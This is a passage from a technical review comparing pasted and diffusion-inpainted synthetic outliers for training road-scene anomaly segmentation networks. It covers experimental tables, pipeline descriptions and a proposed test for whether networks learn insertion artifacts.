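Training on inpainted objects gave the higher AP on both test sets, whereas a network that had mainly learned the traces of one method should do best on objects inserted by that method. RbA also scored higher on Fishyscapes Static after training on inpainted objects (77.6%) than after training on pasted ones (72.2%). Mask2Anomaly's best F1 score there, which balances precision and recall, was almost the same with inpainting (82.0%) and pasting (82.7%).

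This is good evidence against a shortcut tied to one method, such as the hard edge of a mask, but it doesn't rule out traces that the two methods share. De Jorge and colleagues also copy the inpainted object into the original photograph through a mask, with a smoothed border. Diffusion models may also leave traces of their own.

Loiseau's group offers weaker evidence. They trained RbA on all 23,040 inpainted images they had generated and, separately, on 656 they had picked by hand, rejecting partial objects and strong differences in colour saturation. With the smaller of two networks, AP on the anomaly track was 84.8% for the full set and 84.9% for the hand-picked set. If obvious flaws gave the network a harmful shortcut, removing them should have helped. The group suspects that outlier training doesn't require much realism. But the hand-picked set also had far less variety, which could have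 cancelled out a benefit.

Another result from de Jorge's group suggests the opposite. In a separate experiment, they taught ordinary segmentation networks six animal classes using only synthetic animals added to Cityscapes images. They then measured mIoU for cars, people and other known classes in Pascal VOC photographs, which look very different from Cityscapes images.

| Added to the Cityscapes training images | DeepLabv3+ | ConvNeXt | Segmenter |
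|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.2% | 70.5% | 79.9% |
| Whole generated pictures of animals, pasted in | 23.5% | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Inpainted animals | 35.8% | 70.9% | 79.1% |
| Inpainted animals and inpainted known classes | 53.6% | 82.4% | 89.6% |

After training with pasted animal pictures, all three networks became worse at recognising known objects in foreign photographs. That would happen if they had learned to treat a foreign look as a sign of an animal. The inpainted animals did less damage, and clearly so only in DeepLabv3+. When the researchers added the missing inpainted examples of known classes, all three networks did better than with Cityscapes alone.

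There are simpler explanations too. A network with six extra classes has more ways to mislabel a car, and the inpainted cars and people in the last row add variety that Cityscapes lacks. The experiment also involves class labels, not anomaly scores. Still, it shows that inserted known objects are easy to add to the training, and adding them changed mIoU on Cityscapes by at most 0.4 points compared with inpainting animals alone.

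No one seems to have published a test of how an outlier-trained network scores inserted known objects on their own, or of how its scores change with distance from an object's outline.

### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would fill all four cells of the first table and score each one separately, before and after outlier training. Two differences matter:

insertion effect = score of inserted known objects − score of real known objects

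novelty effect = score of real unknown objects − score of real known objects

The change in each effect shows what the training added. In the following example the scores are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| | Real, known | Inserted, known | Real, unknown | Insertion effect | Novelty effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| After training | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

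Here the training added 0.35 to the insertion effect and 0.40 to the novelty effect. Tests on real objects would measure only the novelty effect, so the training would look like a clear success. The fourth cell, inserted unknown objects, is a check on how much the insertion adds to a score that is already high.

The objects need to match as closely as possible. For the unknown ones, researchers could cut a hazard out of one Lost & Found frame and paste it into another from the same street, so that the same object appears both as real and as inserted. For the known ones, they could use three kinds of car:

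- a car cut out of a Cityscapes image and put back in exactly the same place, after the usual rescaling and blending
- a car from a different Cityscapes image
- a car from COCO.

A car pasted back into its own place differs from the original only through the processing, so a high score would have to come from edges, blur or altered noise. A car from another Cityscapes image also differs in lighting and context, and one from COCO differs in colours and style as well. Manhole covers and patches of fresh tar would test whether detectors respond to outlines, because they are real, clearly bounded and part of the road.

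Telling whether detectors respond to novelty or to traces of the insertion requires at least two outlier-trained versions of the same network, one trained on pasted objects and one on inpainted objects, with each tested on both kinds. A third version should receive the same extra training on unaltered street images, to show how much of any change comes from training longer. The most useful measure for each version is the share of inserted cars and people it flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of real unknown pixels. Averaging the scores in narrow bands on either side of each inserted object's outline would show where the response begins.

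Answering part of this question requires no new images or training. De Jorge's test sets already contain inserted cars and people, so scoring those objects separately from the rest of the street would show whether the networks flag them.

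## Can pasted objects be made harder to tell from their scene?

A pasted object can differ from its surroundings in colour, at its edges and in size, and researchers have tried to remove each of these cues. Another option is to keep the cues but make them less useful by also pasting in known objects with their correct labels. A third option is to generate the outliers from street images instead of using foreign objects.

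### Matching the look of the street

To remove the difference in style, Zhang and colleagues re-rendered COCO objects in the style of Cityscapes before pasting them. They used ISSA, an image generator trained only on Cityscapes. Its encoder extracts an image's content and style separately, and its generator can combine the content of one image with the style of another, for example by drawing a COCO suitcase with the colours and textures of a street photograph.

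They trained the same network with and without this step and tested both versions on the real hazards in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, using five anomaly scores.

| Anomaly score | AP, plain pasting | AP, style-aligned | FPR95, plain pasting | FPR95, style-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 32.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% | 18.0% |
| Entropy | 47.1% | 63.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| Largest logit | 51.8% | 67.4% | 12.6% | 9.4% |
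| Free energy | 52.3% | 69.9% | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| Gap between largest and smallest logit | 45.0% | 66.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

Style alignment raised AP by 15.6 to 21.3 points, at least about four times the spread that Tian and colleagues saw between training runs, but lowered FPR95 by only about 3 points. Before any outlier training, free energy had an AP of 25.8% and an FPR95 of 32.3% on this network. Plain pasting therefore added 27 points of AP and accounted for nearly all of the drop in FPR95, while style alignment added another 18 points of AP.

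The look of the training objects clearly matters, but there are two possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues think the foreign style was a shortcut and that removing it made the network learn something more general. But Lost & Found was filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so the re-rendered objects also look more like the test hazards, and the network may simply have had better training examples.

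Road Anomaly could help separate these explanations because its web photographs don't look like Cityscapes. A network that treats a foreign look as a sign of the unknown should raise false alarms all over these images, so removing the shortcut should help there too. A closer match to the Cityscapes camera should help much less. On Road Anomaly, the style-aligned network with free energy reached an AP of 46.4% and an FPR95 of 38.1%, compared with 45.1% and 44.6% for PEBAL. However, the two methods also use different losses, and Zhang's group reports no Road Anomaly result for its own method with plain pasting.

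The generator may also leave traces, such as faint regular patterns. Only the outliers passed through it, so in training any such trace would mark a pixel as unknown with certainty. The network can't have relied on these traces alone, since the real hazards in Lost & Found don't have them. To test whether it partly relied on them, researchers could run some of the street images through the same generator and keep their known labels.

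### Varying the edges

Style alignment doesn't remove the edge where the object meets the street. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) dealt with such edges in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, a paper on instance detection, which means finding one particular item, such as a certain brand of cereal. They pasted photographs of household products into indoor scenes, trained a detector on the results and tested it on real photographs of kitchens. The detector often relied on pasting artifacts rather than on what the products looked like.

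To address this, they made several copies of each scene that differ only in how the objects are blended in, so the edge varies while the product and its label stay the same. The table gives the mean AP over 11 products, where a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Blending in the training images | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9% |
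| Gaussian blur at the edge | 68.9% |
| Poisson blending | 58.4% |
| All three, in different scenes | 72.4% |
| All three, in copies of the same scene | 73.7% |

Poisson blending on its own did worse than no blending. It keeps the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels inside the object, but shifts the object's overall brightness to match the background at its border. In the earlier example, the dark sofa has a brightness of 40 and the road has a brightness of 100. If the mask runs just inside the sofa's outline, it contains no brightness differences to keep, so the whole sofa comes out at 100 and disappears into the road. *DeePaste* (2021), which adds inpainting as another blending method, notes that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object.

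Later work also supports mixing the methods. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) compares four ways of blending and reports that plain pasting did worst, the other three did about equally well, and all four together did clearly better than any one alone.

We can't infer from these results how much varied blending would help an outlier-trained network. The kitchen detector has to tell 11 products apart, so it needs to learn their appearance anyway. In outlier training, all pasted objects share the label "unknown", so a network could learn to recognise hard, blurred and Poisson-blended edges and flag all three. Varied blending makes this shortcut harder to learn, but it would still give the right answer on every training image.

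### Matching size to distance

Random scaling can produce objects of impossible size. In a pinhole camera, an object's height in pixels is

height in pixels = f · height in metres / distance in metres

where f is the focal length in pixels. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, give f as 2,265 for Cityscapes. An object 0.5 m high at a distance of 20 m is therefore 2,265 · 0.5 / 20 ≈ 57 pixels high. At 10 m it would be 113 pixels high, and at 50 m only 23. If random scaling makes a suitcase 300 pixels high at the 20 m point, it looks like a suitcase 2.6 m tall.

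To find the right size without measuring distances, Lis and colleagues assume that the road is flat and compute a perspective map, which gives the number of pixels per metre at each point on the road:

P = (cos θ / H) · (f · tan θ − v)

Here H is the camera's height above the road, θ is its tilt, and v is the point's vertical position relative to the image centre, negative below it. The second bracket is the number of pixels between the point and the horizon. For a level camera 1.5 m above the road, a point 170 pixels below the horizon has P = 170 / 1.5 ≈ 113 pixels per metre, so a half-metre object there is again about 57 pixels high.

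They then place objects at randomly shifted points of a grid on the road surface. The intended size is 0.25 to 0.55 m, or 28 to 62 pixels in this example. They pick objects that already have a suitable size in pixels, which avoids the blur and altered noise of rescaling. A distant car, for example, can be pasted nearby, where it looks the size of a toy. The objects are vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights cut out of Cityscapes itself, so they don't introduce a different camera style either.

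The ablation compares this with spreading objects of any size evenly over the image, and compares networks with and without the perspective map as an extra input. F1 is the component-wise score, and all values are means of three runs.

| Perspective map as input | Pasted objects | F1, obstacle track | AP, obstacle track | F1, LostAndFound-NoKnown | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
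| No | Any size | 43.7% | 73.3% | 48.5% | 74.5% |
| No | Fitted to distance | 52.5% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 86.0% |
| Yes | Any size | 56.1% | 77.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% |
| Yes | Fitted to distance | 67.1% | 75.2% | 68.6% | 87.4% |

Fitting the size of pasted objects to the scene raised F1 by 9 to 16 points but lowered AP on the obstacle track by 2 to 3. Lis and colleagues observe that networks trained on objects of any size often cover large obstacles more completely, but miss small ones and flag small harmless patches. Large obstacles contain most of the obstacle pixels, so covering them more completely raises AP. For a vehicle, finding every obstacle usually matters more than outlining the nearest one exactly.

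The gain doesn't show that impossible sizes were a shortcut, because the two versions differ in object placement as well as size, and the best size range depends on the test. Objects of 0.1 to 0.3 m gave the highest F1 on the Lost and Found training images, while objects of 0.5 to 0.9 m gave the highest on the obstacle track's validation images. Objects of 0.75 to 1.25 m did much worse on both. Much of the benefit may come from training on objects about as large as the hazards in the test, and a detector tuned this way might do less well on larger hazards, such as a fallen tree.

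This training also labels inserted cars and people as obstacles. That suits a task where anything lying on the road counts as an obstacle, but it would teach a network meant to flag only unknown objects to flag inserted known ones too. Tu and colleagues' training on pasted street patches has the same drawback.

### Pasting known objects with known labels

The opposite approach is to paste in cars and people from COCO and label them "car" and "person". Pasting then no longer guarantees that an object is unknown. Suppose a network recognises pasting perfectly but nothing else, and has to give the probability that a pasted pixel is unknown. If a share q of the pasted pixels shows known objects, its best answer is 1 − q, and its average loss is

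−q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q)

If no known objects are pasted, the network can reach zero loss just by detecting which pixels were pasted, so training doesn't push it to learn more. The lowest loss it can reach this way rises to 0.33 if 10% of the pasted pixels belong to known objects, and to 0.69 if half do. To reduce the loss further, the network has to use what the object looks like.

The known objects need to come from the same source as the unknown ones and go through the same scaling, blending and style transfer. If the cars came from Cityscapes and the sofas from COCO, a model could still tell them apart by colour. The labels also need care, because Cityscapes has a separate class for riders, whereas COCO labels a cyclist as a person.

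Two experiments on related tasks suggest that adding objects from known classes in the same way as the outliers could help. Dwibedi and colleagues also pasted in products that the detector was not supposed to find. These distractors had the same kinds of edges as the targets, and adding them raised mean AP from 73.7% to 76.2%. Ten of the 11 products improved, but one, a sauce, fell by almost 11 points. The edges may not explain the whole gain, because the distractors also gave the detector practice in telling similar packages apart. In the experiment with synthetic animals by de Jorge and colleagues, adding inpainted known classes improved the recognition of cars and people in foreign photographs.

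Even if this remedy works as intended, it solves only part of the problem. A network could learn to flag only objects that are both pasted and unlike any known class. This rule correctly ignores every pasted car and flags every pasted sofa, so the training loss would not penalise it. On the road, the network would miss a real suitcase because the suitcase was not pasted into the scene.

To penalise that rule, the training images must contain real unknown objects labelled as unknown. *OpenGAN* (2021) uses the regions of Cityscapes outside the known classes as outliers, so it inserts nothing. These regions worked poorly on their own for Chan and colleagues, but a small selection, checked for known objects, could still be useful alongside pasted unknown objects. Adding pasted known objects as well would cover all four combinations of real or inserted and known or unknown.

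### Generating outliers from street images

Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, use no external dataset for their outliers, to avoid any overlap between training objects and test objects. Their method, NFlowJS, generates outliers with a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into an image through steps that it can also run backwards. Running it backwards from an image patch x to its noise z gives the patch's probability density:

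p(x) = p(z) · |det(∂z/∂x)|

The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around the patch. The flow and the segmentation network learn together:

1. The flow turns noise into a rectangular patch with sides of 16 to 216 pixels.
2. The patch replaces a random part of a street image, with no blending.
3. The segmentation network learns to label the street correctly and to spread its class shares evenly on the patch.
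4. The flow learns to give a high probability to the piece of street that the patch replaced, but also to produce patches on which the class shares are even.

The first aim in step 4 makes the patches look like streets, and the second makes them hard to assign to any class. The resulting patches resemble road, sky, cars and buildings.

Sometimes the flow produces a patch of ordinary road. Training the network to be uncertain there would make it worse at labelling real road, and the usual loss adds to the problem because it has no upper limit. With 19 classes, if road has nearly all of the probability and every other class has 0.0001, the loss is 8.7. If the other classes each have 0.00000001, it is 17.4. Grcić and colleagues instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities and a uniform distribution, which can't exceed 0.59 for 19 classes. With the highest softmax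 probability as the score, this raised AP on the anomaly track's validation images from 57.5% to 63.0%.

The next table compares NFlowJS with DenseHybrid, which comes from the same group and pastes ADE20K objects. The two methods also differ in their losses and scores.

| Test set | AP, flow patches (NFlowJS) | AP, ADE20K objects (DenseHybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 39.4% | 43.9% |
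| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Obstacle track | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Anomaly track | 56.9% | 78.0% |
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted objects) | 52.1% | 72.3% |

Networks trained with flow patches do about as well on small real hazards as those trained with foreign objects, but much worse on the large objects of the anomaly track and on pasted objects. Tu and colleagues' street patches show a similar pattern. To detect small hazards, a network may need to do little more than respond to something that interrupts the road, while a large animal covers so much of the image that the network also has to recognize its interior as anomalous.

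NFlowJS also detects distant objects well. On Lost and Found, its FPR95 rises from 0.7% for objects 5 to 10 m away to 8.8% at 45 to 50 m. For the 2019 detector from Bevandić's group, which was trained on pasted ImageNet boxes, it rises from 7.9% to 52.0%. The range of patch sizes may partly explain NFlowJS's result. The patches have sides of 16 to 216 pixels, which at the Cityscapes focal length match a half-metre object at distances from about 71 m down to 5 m.

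A fair comparison changes only the outliers. Grcić and colleagues made such a comparison on aerial photographs, treating boats and harbours as unknown. Average precision was 38.4% with pasted ADE20K objects and 44.1% with patches generated by a normalizing flow. ADE20K objects are photographed from the ground, so they suit aerial images badly, and the result is weak evidence about street scenes.

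*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) made the comparison for driving with a small, fast network on StreetHazards' simulated scenes. It followed *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation* (2023), which extends DenseHybrid to train on flow patches.

| Training and score | AP, ADE20K objects | AP, flow patches | FPR95, ADE20K objects | FPR95, flow patches |
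|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known/unknown head, scored alone | 22.5% | 3.8% | 31.3% | 69.1% |
| Same training, head and free energy combined | 24.6% | 12.1% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Full DenseHybrid training, head and free energy combined | 23.8% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 19.3% |

Pasted objects gave the higher AP in every row. The gap is largest for the head alone, where the flow had learned only to imitate pieces of street. The head was therefore trained to tell generated street from the original, which hardly helped it find unknown objects. The patches may also have been too similar to the street for the head to learn much. In the last row, the segmentation network's outlier losses also trained the flow, which seems to have made its patches more useful.

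In this experiment, style was a stronger cue for the pasted objects than for the flow patches. The ADE20K objects come from photographs, while the StreetHazards scenes and the test anomalies come from the same game engine. A network that had learned only to tell photographs from computer graphics would have found none of the test anomalies. So the network learned something useful about unknown objects despite the obvious difference in style, although it might have learned more if the styles had matched.

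## How does generative inpainting make synthetic outliers?

An inpainting model fills a masked region of a street photograph using a text prompt such as "a sheep", so it needs no photograph of the outlier. Because the model also uses the surrounding pixels, it can match the sheep's colours and lighting to the street.

### How a diffusion model fills a masked region

Most pipelines for road scenes use Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model trained on captioned images. An encoder compresses the image into a grid of numbers, the latent z_0, and a decoder turns it back into an image. Each cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. An image of 512 by 512 pixels therefore becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 1/48 as many numbers as the image has colour values.

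In training, the latent is mixed with random noise ε:

z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As t increases, a_t falls from almost 1, where z_t has hardly any noise, to almost 0, where z_t is almost all noise. A network learns to predict the noise ε from z_t, t and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, using the prompt in place of the caption.

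Inpainting has to leave the street outside the mask as it was. *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on locating manipulated regions, describes a common way of doing this. After encoding the photograph, the model overwrites the latent outside the mask at every step with the original latent, noised to the same level:

z_t ← m · z_t(generated) + (1 − m) · z_t(original)

The formula has the same form as the one for pasting, but it applies at every denoising step, so the real street is part of the network's input while it generates the sheep. Other inpainting models take the mask and the rest of the picture as extra inputs.

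The decoder processes cells together, so a boundary between cells doesn't produce a clean boundary between pixels, and seams can appear along the mask's edge.

### POC: inpaint on the road, then keep only the object

Placing Objects in Context (POC), a pipeline by De Jorge and colleagues, combines Stable Diffusion with GSAM, a model that segments the objects named in a text prompt.

1. Outline the road in the photograph by giving GSAM the prompt "the road".
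2. Choose a region of random size and position within that area. The user sets the limits.
3. Crop a square around the region and inpaint it with the prompt "A good photo of", followed by the object's name.
4. Run GSAM on the inpainted region, with the object's name as the prompt, to get the object's mask. Discard the image if GSAM finds no such object.
5. Blur the mask and use it to blend the object into the original photograph.

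Applying this method three times to each of the 2,975 Cityscapes images produced 8,925 training images. All objects went on the road except birds, which could appear anywhere.

The last step is the same smoothed-mask blending as in the sofa example. It leaves no bright line here because the redrawn road next to the object is nearly as bright as the original road. The blurred border also keeps some of the object's shadow or reflection, but a long shadow would still end abruptly where the mask falls to zero and the original road returns.

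Blending also restores the original pixels outside the object, where Stable Diffusion slightly alters textures and sometimes visibly changes lane markings. This keeps the markings consistent with their labels.

To check whether guiding the location was worthwhile, de Jorge's group showed people pairs of images, one with the object on the road and one with it at a random location. Participants found the guided version more realistic in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the other 39%. When they had a clear preference, they chose the guided version 70% of the time. De Jorge and colleagues note in their supplement that road fills much of a Cityscapes image, so many random locations are realistic too. The generated object also changes with the location, so participants were partly comparing different objects.

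A second study tested an extra image-to-image pass, which adds some noise to the finished picture and denoises it again to make it look more uniform. The pass brought no significant improvement in 71% of cases and clearly harmed realism in 25%. Participants preferred it in only 4%. The damage was most noticeable on writing and traffic signs. For example, the name on an old perfume shop and "Hotel Austria" on a green road sign became illegible. The group therefore left this pass out.

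They also tried InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture from a written instruction, without a mask. When the instruction was to add a cat to the road, the model tended to replace something already there, such as the emblem on the recording car's bonnet or the edge of the pavement.

### Loiseau's pipeline: inpaint an enlarged crop, then denoise again

Loiseau and colleagues choose a square box at random in the lower three quarters of the image, without first locating the road. Each side of the box is between a quarter and half the length of the image's shorter side, or 256 to 512 pixels in a Cityscapes frame.

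1. Enlarge the box by half in each direction, so that it includes a ring of street. The ring makes up 56% of the crop.
2. Resize the crop to 512 by 512 pixels and fill the inner box with pure noise, but leave the ring clean.
3. Denoise the box with the prompt "A photo of an", followed by the object's name.
4. Outline the object with a segmenter like the one in POC.
5. Resize the whole crop and paste it back, and put the mask in the same position.
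6. Add noise to the inpainted area again, at a strength of 0.65, and denoise it.

Working on a resized crop lets the model draw a small object in more detail than it could in the full frame. The largest boxes lose detail instead, because their crops measure 768 pixels and the model draws them at two thirds of that size. Enlarging the result can leave the object softer than the street around it.

The last step removes the visible square left by pasting the crop. According to the main text, this step adds light noise to the entire picture, but according to the appendix, it changes only the inpainted area, at a strength of 0.65, which is enough to redraw a good deal of detail. The mask comes from the picture before this step, so the object's outline may shift slightly away from its label.

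| | POC | Loiseau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On the road, except birds | Anywhere in the lower three quarters |
| Size | Random region within set limits | Random box of 256 to 512 pixels |
| Lighting | Adapted to the surrounding crop | Adapted to the ring, then adjusted by the second pass |
| Seams | Blurred object mask | Second denoising pass |
| Pixels around the object | Original photograph | Redrawn by the model |

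Neither pipeline ties the object's size to its distance from the camera. In POC, the model corrects this slightly by drawing a bird much smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region. Loiseau's boxes often produce objects that are far too large. The list of 42 objects includes books, bottles and plates, but at the Cityscapes focal length, an object 20 m away would be 2.3 m tall if it filled a 256-pixel box and 4.5 m tall if it filled a 512-pixel box.

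A box covers 3% to 12.5% of the frame, so these outliers are much closer in size to the large objects on the anomaly track than to the small hazards in Lost & Found. POC can produce smaller outliers if the user lowers the limits.

De Jorge's group observed that inpainted objects take on the lighting of the scene, which no standard pasting method achieves, and that the effect is most noticeable in night images.

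### Failed objects and wrong masks

Sometimes the inpainting model continues the road and draws no object. Without a check, that patch of ordinary road could enter the training set labelled as unknown. POC detects this failure when GSAM finds no object to outline.

The check is less useful for partial objects. Some of Loiseau's images show only an animal's head, and a segmenter prompted for a tiger may well accept a head alone. The box is a likely cause of these partial animals. The ring around it must stay unchanged, so an animal drawn too large is cut off at the box's edge. POC's model also tends to fill the whole region it is given, so the object's size depends too much on the region's size.

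Other objects have colours that are too strong for the scene. The guidance scale, which multiplies the prompt's effect on the predicted noise, may explain some of these cases. A high value makes the named object more likely to appear but tends to oversaturate it. Loiseau's group used 15 for inpainting and the default of 7.5 for the second pass.

The group's 656 hand-picked images can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the curators ran out of time and left many good images in the larger set.

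A mask that misses part of an object causes different errors in the two pipelines. If the segmenter misses the legs of a chair, Loiseau's pipeline leaves the legs in the picture and wrongly labels them as street. POC also uses the mask for blending, so it replaces the legs with the original road. The label is then correct, but the chair appears to float. If the mask is too wide, both pipelines label some redrawn road as unknown.

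GSAM also labels complicated scenes poorly. When de Jorge's group used it to label whole Cityscapes images, it reached an mIoU of 42.0%, compared with 79.1% for a DeepLabv3+ trained on that dataset. It scored 75.1% on the animals in Pascal VOC. Its task in the pipeline is much easier, because it processes one small region and is given the name of the object that should be there.

Some labels are wrong even if the picture and the mask are perfect. For example, Loiseau's list of unknown objects includes "baby", but Cityscapes already has a class for people.

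*AnomalyVFM* (2026), which inpaints defects into industrial images, uses another check. It compares a network's features before and after inpainting, and treats a small difference as a sign that no defect appeared. In a road scene, this would detect that a requested llama was never drawn, but not that a car was drawn instead, because a car changes the features too. Searching the image for the requested object by name is a better check for that second error.

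### Traces in a picture that looks right

An inpainted sheep can look perfect and still differ from its surroundings in ways that a network can measure. Much of the difference comes from the encoder and decoder. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attribute this to the loss of camera noise. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best when it returns the average of all the pictures that give the same latent. Suppose an evenly grey patch of road has a brightness of 100 plus random camera noise with a variance of 9. If the latent stores only the 100, the decoder returns 100 everywhere, and the variance drops to zero. Real autoencoders also train on other losses and have a less extreme effect, but they still weaken the fine noise.

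This happens to every pixel that passes through the decoder, inside the mask or outside it. Nebioglu and colleagues attribute 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum, which measures how much coarse and fine detail a picture has, to this round trip alone. They tested detectors of AI-generated images on 30,000 sets of matched pictures, 12,041 of them from Cityscapes. One detector gave these results:

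| Picture | Share flagged as fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph, encoded and decoded | 91% |
| Inpainted, background also decoded | 89% |
| Inpainted, original background restored | 11% |

The detector responded to traces the decoder left in the background and hardly at all to the generated object. It missed most of the pictures that kept their original background, which is the kind POC makes when it blends the object into the untouched photograph.

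That result doesn't establish that POC's traces are harmless, because the detector judges each picture as a whole. Outlier training supplies a label for every pixel, which is closer to forgery localisation, the task of marking the manipulated part of an image. Localisers do better when the background is original. *DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) tested them on inpainted COCO photographs with original and regenerated backgrounds. TruFor, which looks for regions whose noise differs from the rest, reached a mean intersection over union of 0.63 with original backgrounds and 0.11 with regenerated ones. *TGIF2* (2026) reports the same pattern for several recent localisers and attributes the lower scores on regenerated backgrounds to the missing boundary between authentic and manipulated traces.

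In a POC image, all the unknown pixels come from the decoder and almost all the known pixels come from the camera, so the decoder's trace matches the training label almost perfectly. The match is weaker in Loiseau's pipeline because it pastes back the whole crop. If the object fills half of its box, 78% of the pasted pixels show the street and normally keep their street labels, so a network that flagged every decoded pixel as unknown would be wrong about most of them.

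In the second POC study, an image-to-image pass over the finished picture sends the street through the decoder too, so the decoder's trace no longer marks only the object. People disliked the result, but the study measured how realistic the images look to people, and the version they prefer may be easier for a network to separate into object and street. As with style alignment, a variant that takes less compute would be to pass some unaltered street images through the same model.

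Neither would remove every trace, because an inpainted region carries traces of both the denoising and the decoder, while the regenerated background carries only the decoder's. Doi and colleagues trained their localiser to separate three classes of pixel: real, decoded only, and inpainted. It scored 0.45 on images with regenerated backgrounds, four times TruFor's score. A driving network could in principle learn the same distinction.

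None of these forensic studies tested whether driving networks learn to detect such traces. A localiser is trained specifically to find them, but a frozen street network may discard most of the fine noise in its early layers.

Newer generators seem to leave weaker traces in the background. Nebioglu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX.1 with RePaint, which works directly on pixels, without an encoder or decoder. Images were harder to detect when the pipeline altered the background less. The correlation was 0.99, but it is based on only four pipelines. They also suggest that the autoencoder handles faces better than cluttered indoor and street scenes, which is a drawback for road images.

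### Generating the whole scene

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalize or Detect?* that local inpainting can leave the patch inconsistent with its background. They instead generate the whole street scene, including the unknown object.

One method starts from a Cityscapes label map, translates its classes into those of ADE20K, and pastes in the label mask, but not the pixels, of an ADE20K object that Cityscapes lacks. ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that makes it follow a label map, then generates a complete image from the map and a prompt. The prompt describes a dashcam image from one of 100 cities, in one of five kinds of weather, by day or by night, which gives 1,000 combinations. It also names the object and places it on the road.

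All pixels now come from the same generator, so decoder traces no longer distinguish the unknown object from the street around it. The images also contain generated cars and people with correct labels, which serve as the inserted known objects that outlier training usually lacks. The method also changes the scene's conditions, so a night prompt can produce the black skies that pasting leaves out. Gao and colleagues still use AnomalyMix alongside these images, so training still includes pasted objects with their usual cues.

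This approach makes the labels less reliable than in POC, which leaves the street and its labels almost untouched, because the generator may draw any part of the scene differently from the map. The unknown object is the most likely to be drawn wrong, since its outline often doesn't suit its surroundings. The generator may leave it out, change its shape or turn it into something more common on a street.

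To filter out these failures, Gao's group gives SAM the bounding box of the pasted mask and compares the outline SAM produces with the original mask. They count an intersection over union below 0.7 as a failure. They also discard objects that an existing segmentation network classifies with very high confidence, since these probably belong to a known class. If an object passes both checks, they correct its mask and keep the image. Otherwise they generate a new image.

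The certainty check may remove some of the most useful examples. Outlier training should correct a network that confidently calls a real sofa "road", but a well-drawn synthetic sofa that caused the same mistake would fail the check. During training, the group also ignores the 20% of generated pixels with the highest segmentation loss, which removes many label errors and probably some difficult but correctly labeled pixels.

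More recent work focuses on weather and placement. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) reports that Mask2Anomaly's performance drops sharply in bad weather. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a two-part generator. One part uses label maps to generate street scenes in clear, rainy, foggy, snowy, cloudy or night conditions. The other is trained to place boxes in the drivable area, and a diffusion model fills them with objects. The training set has 10,230 images with 93 types of anomaly, in settings including tunnels, highways and petrol stations.

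Liu, Li and colleagues criticise Loiseau's random boxes for ignoring scene geometry, and scale their own boxes by a perspective rule. The printed formula makes a box's height inversely proportional to its vertical position y. If y is measured downward from the top of the image, as is usual, this makes nearby objects smaller than distant ones, which is the opposite of the perspective map of Lis and colleagues. The code may well differ from the formula.

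The group also selected its 1,200 test images by hand from the 10,230 training images. Unless the group removed those images from the training set, a network trained on the full set would be tested on images it was trained on.

Placing objects is harder for driving-video generators than for image generators, because each object must stay plausible from frame to frame. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) presents Dream4Drive, which inserts objects into video of varied driving scenes. It is still an open problem to keep the inserted objects' paths within the drivable area, and clear of pedestrians and other vehicles, without manual checks.

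## Does inpainting train better anomaly segmentation than pasting?

Training on inpainted objects gives clearly better results than training on pasted ones when the test scenes look like Cityscapes. On web photographs, inpainting has mostly made little difference and has sometimes done worse. The two studies that seem to disagree about this mostly used different test sets.

De Jorge and colleagues replaced the pasted COCO objects in three methods with inpainted objects made from the same class names, and kept the number of training steps the same.

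| Test set | Method | AP, pasted | AP, inpainted | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Mask2Anomaly | 64.5% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RPL | 58.4% | 69.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RbA | 70.9% | 78.9% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Obstacle track | Mask2Anomaly | 94.8% | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Obstacle track | RPL | 94.3% | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
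| Obstacle track | RbA | 98.2% | 98.4% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Road Anomaly | Mask2Anomaly | 78.9% | 78.0% | 18.5% | 24.6% |
| Road Anomaly | RPL | 59.2% | 64.2% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Road Anomaly | RbA | 83.4% | 83.0% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Anomaly track | Mask2Anomaly | 94.7% | 92.1% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| Anomaly track | RPL | 78.3% | 68.0% | 18.1% | 46.8% |
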